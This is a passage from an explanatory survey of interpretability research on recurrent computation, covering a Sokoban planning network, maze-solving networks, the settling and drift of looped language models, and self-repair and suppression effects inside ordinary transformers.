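The shortest account this evidence supports is "The network extends paths from both ends and drops those that fail." From this, a reader can predict that extra ticks will lead to more complete plans and that an open path will replace a blocked one, but not which of two open paths will survive. Predicting that requires two more sentences: "The network favors straight lines. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker."

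It would be wrong to say that the network looks for the shortest path, although that description fits most of what it does. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished paths for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network kept the longer path because straight-line extension brought it to the target with a higher activation. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. Training had penalised every move, but the path channels don't record path length. The network usually finds short paths because they tend to connect first.

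Other experiments tested particular parts of the account.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The path channels carry the plan | Erase what a group of channels has kept from earlier moves | The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and 10.5% for the other 37 |
| They control the player | Edit the box and player channels to produce a different move | The move changed as intended in 88.1% of cases |
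| Negative values make a path weaken | Make the negative value next to a weakening path positive | The path no longer weakened in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones |

The first result isn't just due to the larger number of path channels, because erasing 37 of them at random still lowered the share solved by 41.3 per cent. The 48.9 per cent figure is much less convincing, because Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that backtracking is only one cause of negative values in short-term channels, along with competition between directions and avoiding pushes that would trap a box.

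None of these figures measures how often the account in words predicts what the network will do. Someone could measure this by turning the account into a program and comparing its plans with the network's on new levels.

The account also fits the average of the kernels better than it fits individual kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues saw a clear pattern when they averaged the kernels that extend paths, but most of the individual kernels they showed for "box down" did not match it. The averaged pattern seems to be a stable result of training, since it also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts.

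Parts of the network remain undescribed. Twenty-one channels have no label, and some of them seem to matter on harder levels. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't explain when this happens. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares, for unknown reasons. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the plan for no apparent reason. The way the network turns small differences into decisions may be part of the cause, but it doesn't explain where the differences come from.

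The short account, "it extends paths from both ends", also leaves out the size of each update, as does "each step corrects towards the target". After model surgery that let the network play on larger boards, it solved a zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on all larger ones. The activations faded as the path grew, so the two ends never met. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve the zigzag up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, on a different level of 40 by 40 squares, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The short account describes the design of all three versions of the network, but a reader needs to know how strongly each one extends paths to predict how far a plan will reach.

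### The maze solvers and their supposed algorithm

Some neural networks solve mazes by repeating the same block of layers. One of them, DT-Net, published in 2022, was trained only on 9-by-9 mazes but could solve far larger ones if it ran for more iterations. Its creators suggested that it had learned to converge to a fixed point, and researchers at the time took such results as a sign that these networks learn a scalable algorithm.

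Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues confirmed the results on larger mazes in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every maze they tried, up to 99 by 99 squares. Earlier tests had changed only the size of the mazes. In both training and testing, every maze had started in a dead end and contained no loops, so the researchers varied these features too.

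DT-Net's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent when the start could have more than one exit. The accuracy of a second network, PI-Net, fell from 100 to 94 per cent. More iterations didn't help. Adding loops to the mazes also sharply lowered both networks' accuracy.

DT-Net's errors on mazes with loops suggested that it was using a known procedure called dead-end filling. The procedure fills in each dead end, other than the start and the finish, back to the nearest junction, and repeats until no dead ends remain. This leaves only the solution if the maze has no loops. Any loops also remain, because they have no dead ends to fill, and DT-Net's answers contained such loops too. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time, including many cases where both were wrong.

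This is strong evidence, since few procedures would make the same mistakes. But DT-Net often fails in loop-free mazes where the start has several exits, and dead-end filling still works there. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude only that DT-Net approximates dead-end filling in mazes that start in a dead end. They could not clearly identify an algorithm in the other networks they trained. Including even a few mazes with loops in the training data made the networks much more accurate overall, but worse at scaling up to larger mazes. It also made the networks' behaviour harder to match to any procedure.

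The suggestion that DT-Net settles at a fixed point was also mostly wrong. After 3,000 iterations, its hidden state was still alternating in at least 79 of 100 mazes at every size listed, usually between two points but on some mazes between two loops. Its answers were still correct. PI-Net always reached a fixed point but made mistakes on the largest mazes.

Calling DT-Net's method "dead-end filling" helps readers predict particular wrong answers. But the name also implies that the network shares the procedure's other properties, including success from any starting point, which nobody had checked when they tested only for size. Similarly, calling the Sokoban network's method "bidirectional search" might lead someone who knows the textbook methods to expect the network to compare positions of the whole board, when it actually plans for each box separately.

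Describing a network's steps in plain words is a weaker claim than naming its algorithm, but it can be more useful when the network fails. Taufeeque and colleagues had traced how paths grow, so they could explain why their network failed on large levels and partly repair it. Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net's accuracy falls as the number of exits from the start increases, but they saw no pattern in its wrong answers. Some were off by a pixel or two, and others by large parts of the route.

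## What happens on each pass through a looped language model?

Looped language models repeat a block of layers, like the maze solvers, but they process text. Researchers can check a partial route against the maze, but they have no known correct intermediate states for ordinary text. Most research on these models has therefore started with how the hidden state changes between passes.

### How the text enters the loop

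In most looped language models, a few opening layers run once before the repeated block and a few closing layers run once after it. For example, researchers converted a small version of Meta's Llama into a looped model with four opening layers, six repeated layers and four closing layers. With 32 passes, the model runs 192 layers of computation inside the loop.

Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance, has no separate opening or closing layers. The text enters the loop once, as the starting state, and after that exists only in the hidden state. In Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, the loop starts from random numbers, and the output of the opening layers enters again on every pass. Engineers call this repeated entry input injection.

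*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports the effects of adding random noise to a model's starting state. With noise four times as large as the state, every model that takes in the text only once produced broken or unrelated writing. Noise fifty times as large as the state had little effect on models with input injection, which get a fresh copy of the text on the next pass.

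### Why input injection helps the state settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues partly explain the effect in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), using an equation from the developers of Parcae:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e).

Here x(t) is the hidden state after t passes, and e is the output of the opening layers, which stays the same on every pass. A and B are matrices, and R stands for everything nonlinear in the block.

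If we ignore R, the outcome depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ(A) is below 1, the influence of the starting state fades and the state approaches a fixed point that depends only on the text. For example, in the rule "halve the number and add 3", A is 0.5 and B e is 3, so the state settles. If A were 1, the state would grow by 3 on every pass and never settle.

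Transformer layers add their results to the state they receive instead of replacing it. Without input injection, the old state passes into the new one in full, so A is the identity matrix and ρ(A) is exactly 1. With injection, a learned matrix blends the old state with the text, and A is the part of that matrix that acts on the old state. If A's entries start out random with standard deviation σ and the state contains D numbers, ρ(A) is initially close to σ√D when D is large. Xavier initialisation, a common way of choosing the starting weights, makes ρ(A) about 0.82, so training begins in the stable range, below 1.

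After training, Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.48 for the converted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 for two other converted models, and 0.24 for Huginn. These low values make settling more likely but do not guarantee it, because R also depends on the state. If A keeps 0.5 of a disturbance and R adds 0.7 of it, the disturbance grows by a fifth on every pass. The equation also doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, which repeatedly rescale the whole state, so Huginn's 0.24 is weak evidence about why it settles.

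Experiments by Blayney and colleagues give better evidence. None of the untrained 12-layer designs they tried was stable without input injection. Most were stable with it, but a model with Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps was not. In one design without injection, the state grew without limit, so each new update changed its direction less. The state seemed to settle because its direction stopped changing.

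They also trained small versions of Parcae, using at most 16 passes, in which a single number replaced A. When that number was 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse once the model ran for more passes than in training. When it was 0.25, the model behaved consistently for up to 128 passes.

### Three models that settle and one that drifts

In their main comparison, Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 passes each on 256 mathematical word problems from the GSM8K collection: Ouro (1.4 billion weights), Huginn (3.5 billion), the converted Llama (about 1 billion) and Parcae (770 million). At every layer, they measured how far the state was from its value on the last pass. This distance quickly became small in Huginn, Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

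When a model settles, the state still changes within each pass. Suppose a block has two layers, the first of which adds 4 and the second of which halves the result. Starting from 0, the state goes to 4, 2, 6, 3, 7, 3.5, and approaches an endless alternation between 8 and 4. The block has a fixed point at 4, because 4 becomes 8 and then 4 again, and the state after the adding layer has its own fixed point at 8. Blayney and colleagues proved that, for any number of layers, if the block has a fixed point, the state after each layer has one too. If a full pass returns the state to where it began, every layer receives the same input as on the previous pass and gives the same output, so the state repeats the same cycle through the layers.

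The behaviour of each layer's attention must then settle too. Attention is the mechanism by which a layer brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an attention pattern is a table of how much each token draws on each of the others. If S(X) is the pattern for a layer's input X, then from one pass to the next

‖S(X(t)) − S(X(t−1))‖ ≤ (Bκ/√d) ‖X(t) − X(t−1)‖.

Here, B is an upper limit on the size of the input, κ measures the size of the attention weights, and d is the number of dimensions in which the layer compares tokens. When the state stops changing, the right-hand side is zero, so the attention pattern can't change either. In the experiments, each layer's attention pattern closely resembled its own pattern on other passes. This held even for Ouro for eight passes, but not on much later ones.

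Whether Ouro settles seems to depend on its size. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* counts a token as settled if the last few steps of its state are less than a quarter as long as the first few. By that standard, 93 to 96 per cent of tokens settled in the version with 2.6 billion weights, but only 10 to 19 per cent in the one with 1.4 billion. This is a weaker test than reaching a fixed point, because steps can keep getting shorter and still add up to an unlimited distance, as steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. Blayney and colleagues found that the smaller Ouro's steps also become short eventually, but its state keeps drifting.

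### The same stages on every pass

To find out what the layers do, Blayney and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones. Earlier research had identified three rough stages in ordinary models. Some layers mix information from many tokens. The middle layers then build a representation useful for answering questions about the text, and the last layers refine the prediction of the next token.

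They scored mixing from 0, when each token draws on just one token, to 1, when it draws equally on all the tokens available to it. They plotted this score layer by layer and compared the resulting profile with that of an ordinary model. For the models with opening and closing layers, they plotted the opening layers, then a single pass of the block, then the closing layers.

| Looped model | Correlation with the ordinary model's mixing profile |
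|---|---|
| Converted Llama | 0.89 |
| Parcae | 0.81 |
| Ouro | 0.47 |
| Huginn | −0.24 |

The converted Llama inherited its stages from the original model, so the more interesting cases are Parcae and Ouro, which were trained as looped models from the start. Ouro's match is only moderate, although it reaches 0.64 on the first pass. Huginn has no recognisable mixing stages. Blayney and colleagues suggest that its constant rescaling prevents the unusually large activations that the stages depend on. When they removed the source of such activations from the converted Llama, its mixing stages no longer resembled those of an ordinary model.

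Two further tests tracked the later stages. Simple classifiers trained on the state at each layer answered science questions most accurately when they used states from the middle layers. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate states to see what it would predict from them. These predictions generally improved towards the end of each pass. In later passes through Ouro, they got worse before improving. Ouro has no closing layers, so each pass has to end with something close to a prediction, which the early layers of the next pass turn back into a more general representation.

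A short explanation for Parcae, the converted Llama and, less exactly, Ouro is therefore "Each pass mixes information between tokens, builds a representation of the text, and refines the prediction." A reader can use this to predict roughly what a given layer does on any pass within the range used in training, but not what the tenth pass adds to the ninth. Huginn's early passes, however, seem to build the representation gradually, since the classifiers improved for about ten passes and then levelled off.

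### Orbits and drifts

Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn, reported in 2025 that the state sometimes circles without settling (an "orbit") or slides steadily in one direction (a "slider"). Blayney and colleagues checked every token of the GSM8K test questions and found these movements in only about 0.02 per cent. The share rose to 0.14 per cent when they added a long opening prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used to tell Huginn to be a careful and thoughtful assistant, and 2.8 per cent of questions then contained at least one such token. The exact figures depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye. Even on the question with the largest orbit, the stages within each pass stayed much the same.

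Rare movements could still matter if they occur where the model's task is difficult. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), Park and Rusch tested whether oscillation is useful in two looped networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Neither network is a language model. In one, FPRM, the state flips from side to side as it nears a solution. In the other, HRM, it spirals inwards.

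Near the solution, they split the state's distance from its fixed point into a slow oscillating part, u, and the rest, r:

u(t+1) = S u(t)

r(t+1) = A r(t) + B u(t).

The matrices S, A and B come from the Jacobian at the fixed point and are not those in the Parcae equation. The oscillating part affects the rest through B, so the rest can't settle faster than the oscillation does. For example, a disturbance that halves at each step falls below a hundredth of its original size in 7 steps, but takes around 40 if an oscillation that shrinks by only 10% per step keeps feeding into it.

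At this late stage, oscillation only delays settling. Park and Rusch removed or halved the oscillating part once and then let the network continue. The settling time changed by about as much as the equations predicted, and FPRM's answers stayed the same. Without the slow part's contribution, typical settling times fell from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM.

The flipping part of each update seems to help FPRM before its answer stabilises. Halving it during that period lowered final accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, though the size of the loss is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1 points). Removing a similar amount of movement in another direction lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Halving the flipping part after the answer had stabilised had no effect. Nobody has reported the same test on Huginn's orbits.

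Park and Rusch also built a network in which certain rotations of the state can't affect the answer. The state may keep rotating after everything else has settled, so whether it has settled depends on whether these rotations count as changes. When they ignored the rotations, the network stopped on Sudoku puzzles after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and only 0.1 per cent of the answers it stopped on were wrong.

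### When later passes undo a right answer

A looped model's internal state can keep changing long after its prediction has stopped changing. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* found that in Ouro, Parcae and a converted model called Rec-OLMo, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens were fixed after one pass. Most of the later change made the model more confident in a token it had already picked. Huginn was slower, with 33 per cent fixed after one pass and 90 per cent after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes. The difficulty of mathematics problems made almost no difference to how often the leading token changed or how many states settled.

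Extra passes can also turn correct predictions into wrong ones, which Fu, You and colleagues call latent overthinking in *Think-at-Hard* (2025). They trained a model with Ouro's design on worked solutions to reasoning problems and checked its predictions after one pass and after two. The first pass got 73.1 per cent of tokens right. The second corrected another 8.7 per cent but made 2.1 per cent wrong that had been right, bringing the total to 79.7 per cent. Running a second pass only where the first was wrong would have brought it to 81.8 per cent.

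That ideal rule requires knowing the right token in advance. Fu and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network to predict which tokens need another pass. Their model skipped the second pass on 93 per cent of tokens and still beat models that always repeat, by about 4 percentage points on average across nine tests. So the sentence "each pass improves the answer" is true on average but false for many tokens.

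The harm grows when a model runs for more passes than it did in training. Both basic versions of Ouro were trained with four passes and predict the next token of a prompt best after three or four. After six, the smaller version's accuracy had fallen from 60.5 to 58.0 per cent. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller version's accuracy on GSM8K problems was about 20 per cent below its peak after eight passes.

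Drift is one cause, but making the state settle does not fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues trained one-layer looped models to add four-digit numbers and varied where the layer rescales its state. When the layer rescaled only the input to each computation, the model worked well for a while, but then its state grew until accuracy collapsed. When the layer rescaled the state itself, the state stayed within bounds but settled where the answers were poor, so reaching a fixed point is no evidence that the answer is right.

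### Training a model to settle in the right place

Yang and colleagues then added a training penalty whenever the spectral radius of the loop's full Jacobian became too large, and varied the number of passes at random. Unlike ρ(A), this spectral radius accounts for the nonlinear part of the block. On GSM8K, the drop in accuracy after eight passes shrank from about 20 per cent to 8 per cent, and peak accuracy rose by 4 per cent.

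A more direct approach is to define the output as a fixed point. In *Solve the Loop* (2026), Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad describe Attractor Models, in which an ordinary transformer makes a first guess, y₀, and a smaller network, T, refines it. The output is the state y* that satisfies

y* = T(y*, y₀).

A standard equation-solver finds y* by combining several recent attempts. It stops when applying T again would barely change the result, so the number of steps varies from case to case. One such model, with 770 million weights, outperformed a 1.3-billion-weight transformer trained on twice as much text.

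In terms of the equation, the loop finds a state that T leaves unchanged. The path to that state no longer matters, so a description can omit it. But this description is equally true of every Attractor Model, whatever its training, and doesn't specify which state the loop will find for a given text.

During training, the first guess also moved closer to the fixed point, until Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver with little loss of quality. They call this equilibrium internalisation. By then the ordinary transformer does most of the computation, so describing the loop would explain little of the model's behaviour.

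### Loops that follow a recognisable procedure

Researchers can say more about what a pass computes when they design the task themselves, because they then know the correct intermediate results. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small models on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. A real-world example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", which requires finding John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They kept 5 per cent of the facts out of the training questions, then tested the models on questions that combined those facts.

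An ordinary four-layer model failed completely, but a model that ran its four layers two or more times could succeed. Using the logit lens, Kohli and colleagues saw the intermediate person appear before the answer. The intermediate person also appeared in an ordinary eight-layer model, but that model failed at the second step. Their explanation is that an ordinary model may store a fact only in its early layers, too soon for the second step to use it, while a looped model uses the same layers again, so the fact is still available.

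*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used longer chains. Its models read a shuffled list of arrows joining 16 numbered nodes in a circle, then had to follow the arrows for a given number of hops from a starting node. Training scored only the final node, but the researchers knew every node along the way.

A looped model that applied a block of four layers eight times learned the task in all five training runs. A model with 32 separate layers, trained the same way, failed in all five, but succeeded in four out of five at a lower learning rate. Linear probes showed that the two models solved the task differently when both learned it. In the looped model, the nodes became readable one after another over successive passes, while in the 32-layer model nearly all of them became readable only in the last few layers.

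The number of hops a looped language model makes on each pass, where a hop means following one arrow, depends on how many passes the model had in training, so a summary of the rate has to state that number. A model with eight passes and eight hops made roughly one hop per pass, although the first hop took about two passes and a later pass made two hops. A model with only four passes fitted several hops into each. With 16 passes, two of three runs made about one hop per pass and finished early, while in the third most of the intermediate nodes never became readable.

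Sesodia and colleagues also tested the summary by intervening. They copied in part of the state from a run that had started at a different node on the same circle. When they did this after the second pass in two training runs, and after the sixth in another, the model always finished the copied walk and gave that walk's answer. They then copied in a state from a run with a different set of arrows. If the state holds just the current node, the model should carry on from that node along the arrows in its own input. It did so in only one of five training runs. The loop builds on the copied state, but "it holds the current node and follows the next arrow" is too simple a summary for most of these models.

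It is also unclear how far such results apply to models trained on ordinary text. The largest model in these tests had 26 million weights. Sesodia and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to read Huginn's passes as text found little sign of a chain of steps.

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, found a procedure without knowing which intermediate results to look for. Their method starts from an existing estimate of how much training on one example, z, affects the model's error on another, z′. The estimate compares the weight changes that would reduce the error on each. In a looped model, the same weights act on every pass, so the total for the repeated block splits exactly into one term per pass:

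influence(z, z′) = I₁(z, z′) + I₂(z, z′) + … + I_τ(z, z′),

where τ is the number of passes.

They applied this to a small model that reports whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. It was right on every test string of 40 bits, although its training strings had at most 21. For the input 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four passes, so they looked for a cycle in the hidden state. They found one that returned close to its starting point every four passes and moved through four clusters in a nearly fixed order. Whether the running count of 1s in that input is odd or even also repeats every four steps, in the order even, odd, odd, even.

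To test the idea, Kaissis and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a table that gave one answer for each of the four clusters. The table was right on all new alternating strings and on about 93 per cent of the general 40-bit test strings, where guessing would be right half the time. However, the original network still produced the hidden states, so the result is stronger evidence that the four clusters stand for odd or even than for any account of how one state turns into the next.

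In a looped chat model with 328 million weights, the last pass usually accounted for at least half the total influence measured by the same method, however many passes the model ran. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the state may record how far the loop has progressed. A settling loop could produce this pattern without such a record, because the effect of a small change made on an early pass shrinks on every later pass.

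### What can be put into a sentence

Words work best here when they describe what the layers and passes do, such as mixing tokens, refining a prediction, looking up a second fact, or following an arrow. Each description lets a reader predict something specific, such as what the logit lens will show at a certain point or whether the model will succeed on a new combination of facts.

The findings about settling are harder to put into words. Sentences such as "the state approaches a fixed point" or "the state flips from side to side" describe the shape of a path, but not what the positions along it mean or how quickly the state settles. The small Parcae models with A set to 0.25 and to 1 have the same layers and training, and someone who knew only what their stages do could not tell which would still work on the hundredth pass. Park and Rusch could use a spectrum to find the delay that oscillations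 cause near a solution, but they had to intervene to discover that similar movements help earlier on, and they still can't say in words what those movements contribute.

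## Do ordinary transformers contain feedback?

Each layer of an ordinary transformer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads. A layer can also use what lower layers produced for earlier tokens. But a later layer's output can't reach an earlier layer until the model has picked a token and started processing the next one. So a true control loop, which measures the result of each correction and corrects again, can exist only across generated tokens. Within one pass, later layers could at most approximate a few rounds of such a loop.

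Researchers have nonetheless found effects within a single pass that look like regulation. To count as the model correcting itself, such an effect should depend on the distance from some target and stop when the target is reached, unlike a fixed response, which depends only on its input, whether or not the result is right.

### Losing less than expected

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured the score that the model gave its original top answer. The score often fell by much less than the layer had been contributing. A later attention layer contributed more than usual, and some late layers that normally lower the top answer's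 score lowered it less. These responses, called self-repair, restored about 70 per cent of the loss for middle layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, from several models and tested the models on ordinary text. Many later layers partly repaired the damage, but unevenly. The damage from removing the same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and barely repaired on another, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

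Part of the repair is plain arithmetic. Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, a normalisation step divides the running total by its overall size, S. Removing a head usually shrinks the total to a smaller size, S′, so the division leaves everything else larger:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution.

Suppose the right token has a score of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of that score, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31, instead of −0.5. The loss is more than a third smaller, even though no later layer has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

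Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The neuron has stopped subtracting only because the head's signal is gone, but the model seems to have repaired 70 per cent of the damage.

### Does anything switch on?

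Removing a component tests only one level of damage, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a response that was always there. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the level. They asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to different strengths, λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the original answer:

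contribution = own + γλ.

"Own" is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others fairly well. A backup that waits for damage would instead stay flat and then jump. For 52 of the components γ was negative, so they opposed the signal in the undamaged model too. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the straight line no longer fits when the signal goes far beyond full reversal.

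Some components look like backups. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads do most of the copying. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three. Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. About 80 per cent of the growth in these heads' importance remained when the researchers held normalisation fixed, so normalisation was not the main cause.

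*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that these heads attend less to a name when the main heads have already copied it. Removing the main heads therefore makes these heads attend more to the name, without any need to detect damage. Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit followed their straight-line rule.

The backup heads come closest to making a correction, because they respond to something like whether a task still needs doing. Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader hypothesis, that each layer treats its input as a guess at the answer and reduces the remaining error. Some heads contribute less when researchers feed the heads' own output back in as input, as if the task were already done, which supports the hypothesis. One piece of evidence against it is that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of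 heads that perform some basic tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence.

If models held the answer near a target, we might expect similar damage to produce similar repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes on the same kind of name task, after removing attention heads that contributed 0.5 to the correct name's lead.

| | 410 million weights | 12 billion weights |
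|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Amount restored | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the right name's lead | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Suppression before the damage, as a share of the lead | 25% | 5% |

The smaller model recovered more than it lost, while the larger one recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Much of the difference depends on how much suppression each model could release. The description "later layers make up the loss" fits both models but leaves out the size of the response.

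### Suppression and confidence

Much of that suppression comes from heads that counteract copying. McDougall and colleagues studied one such head, L10H7, in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers then removed everything the head does except attending to words the model was about to predict and lowering those words' scores. This reduced version accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on predictions across ordinary web text.

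"It lowers the score of a word that earlier layers are about to copy" is therefore a good rule description. This description also predicts self-repair, because removing the heads that copy leaves less to suppress. L10H7 and a similar head accounted for 39 per cent of the repair in the name task. But L10H7 doesn't measure whether copying is a mistake, and in the name task it lowers the score of "Mary", the right answer. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

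Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression develops to correct an overshoot. In their four smaller models, the middle layers favoured the right name more strongly than the final output did, but in the two largest, the preference was strongest at the output. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits the idea but doesn't establish it.

Other components change how confident a prediction is without changing which token ranks first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons in the last layer that add to the running total in directions that barely affect any token's score directly. These neurons make the total larger, so normalisation shrinks all the scores. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets 88 per cent of the probability they share. Dividing both scores by 1.25 lowers this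 to 83 per cent, and the first token still ranks higher.

One such neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes more active when a passage repeats, which is when the model is usually very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues limited the neuron to its average activity from the first reading, the entropy of the predictions (how widely they spread probability among tokens) fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron acts like a hedge, slightly worsening correct predictions but limiting the penalty for confident mistakes. Its activity depends partly on attention heads that detect repetition, and it has no access to the right answer.

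*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account of the mechanism. In a version of GPT-2 Medium without normalisation, removing the three strongest confidence neurons no longer affected prediction error. That version was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86.

### Layers that reverse each other

Layers also oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The average was about −0.2 in affected models, whereas unrelated outputs would score close to zero. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the exceptions, so the pattern can't explain its self-repair.

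When the researchers strengthened one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more, almost linearly. The next layer's Jacobian showed that the layer almost completely cancelled changes in some of that output's strongest directions and amplified changes in others by about half.

The cancellation resembles a single step of a control loop with a gain of 1, which is enough to remove the whole error. But the next layer has different weights, so it does not repeat the step. When a layer amplifies a change, it does the opposite of correcting it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. That would be closer to a check, but they have not tested it.

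During training, a program compares each prediction with the actual next token and uses the error to adjust the weights. The trained model has no such comparison available during a pass. "Training produced responses that tend to reduce errors" is therefore safer than "the model corrects itself". A description such as "this component opposes that signal in proportion to its strength" is more useful than either.

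### How self-repair misleads researchers

Researchers often label a component by removing it and seeing what gets worse. Self-repair can make an important component look minor in this test. In the name task, the three main heads seem to matter little when removed alone, and so do their backups. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues proved that researchers who examine each component only in the intact model may be unable to tell a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for components whose removal matters more than it did before. Given one known backup and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best standard method they tested on the intact model.

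The label "backup" can mislead too, because it describes the heads' role in one task. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads sometimes do the copying themselves in other text. Results also depend on how researchers remove a component. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing a neuron's activity with zero can weaken its signal on one prompt and reverse it on another.

Removal experiments still have some value because repair is usually incomplete, so the most important components tend to stand out. Rushing and Nanda expect most of the errors to be in borderline cases. A better description would state the condition, such as "These heads copy the name, and if they fail, those other heads do more of the copying."

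### The loop through text

A model can use the loop through its generated text to correct its work, for example by drafting a summary, counting the words and shortening it to meet a limit. It can do the same in a chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. Repeated paraphrasing has no target like the word limit, and the text tends to fall into a cycle.

Wang and colleagues found two-step cycles when they started from 1,000 English sentences and paraphrased them repeatedly. In each round, a model produced ten paraphrases, and the most probable one became the next input. Their score compares each text only with the one two rounds earlier, so a text that had stopped changing would also score 1. The evidence for alternation comes from comparing every pair of rounds, which showed that even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones.

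Wang and colleagues' explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible, since the original is itself a good paraphrase of its paraphrase. As the rounds continued, consecutive versions became easier to predict from each other. Other reversible tasks gave similar results on paragraphs, with scores of 0.86 for polishing and 0.65 for making informal text formal. Translation scored 0.87, but this is weaker evidence because translating back and forth between two languages alternates by design.

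The cycle also survived small disturbances. Replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Raising the sampling temperature made successive versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the text became nonsense.

A reader told that "it falls into a two-step cycle" can predict that the next version will resemble the one before last, but can learn the two wordings only by running the loop. The description also doesn't include the round in which the cycle begins, and the score can't show this because it averages over the whole run.

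The explanation is better at predicting the cycle's length. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new text to differ from both, a three-step cycle appeared. This makes sense if the model tends to produce a few wordings and can't reuse either of the last two. Predicting when a loop's behaviour will change takes measurements and equations, as in Jones's forecasts.

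Researchers have since applied the same vocabulary to conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites, for example, the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude 4, in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. This label is more informative than "it falls into a cycle" because readers can tell from it what the conversation will be about, but they can't tell which openings lead there or how many turns it takes.

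## What can tools that translate activations into text say about a repeated computation?

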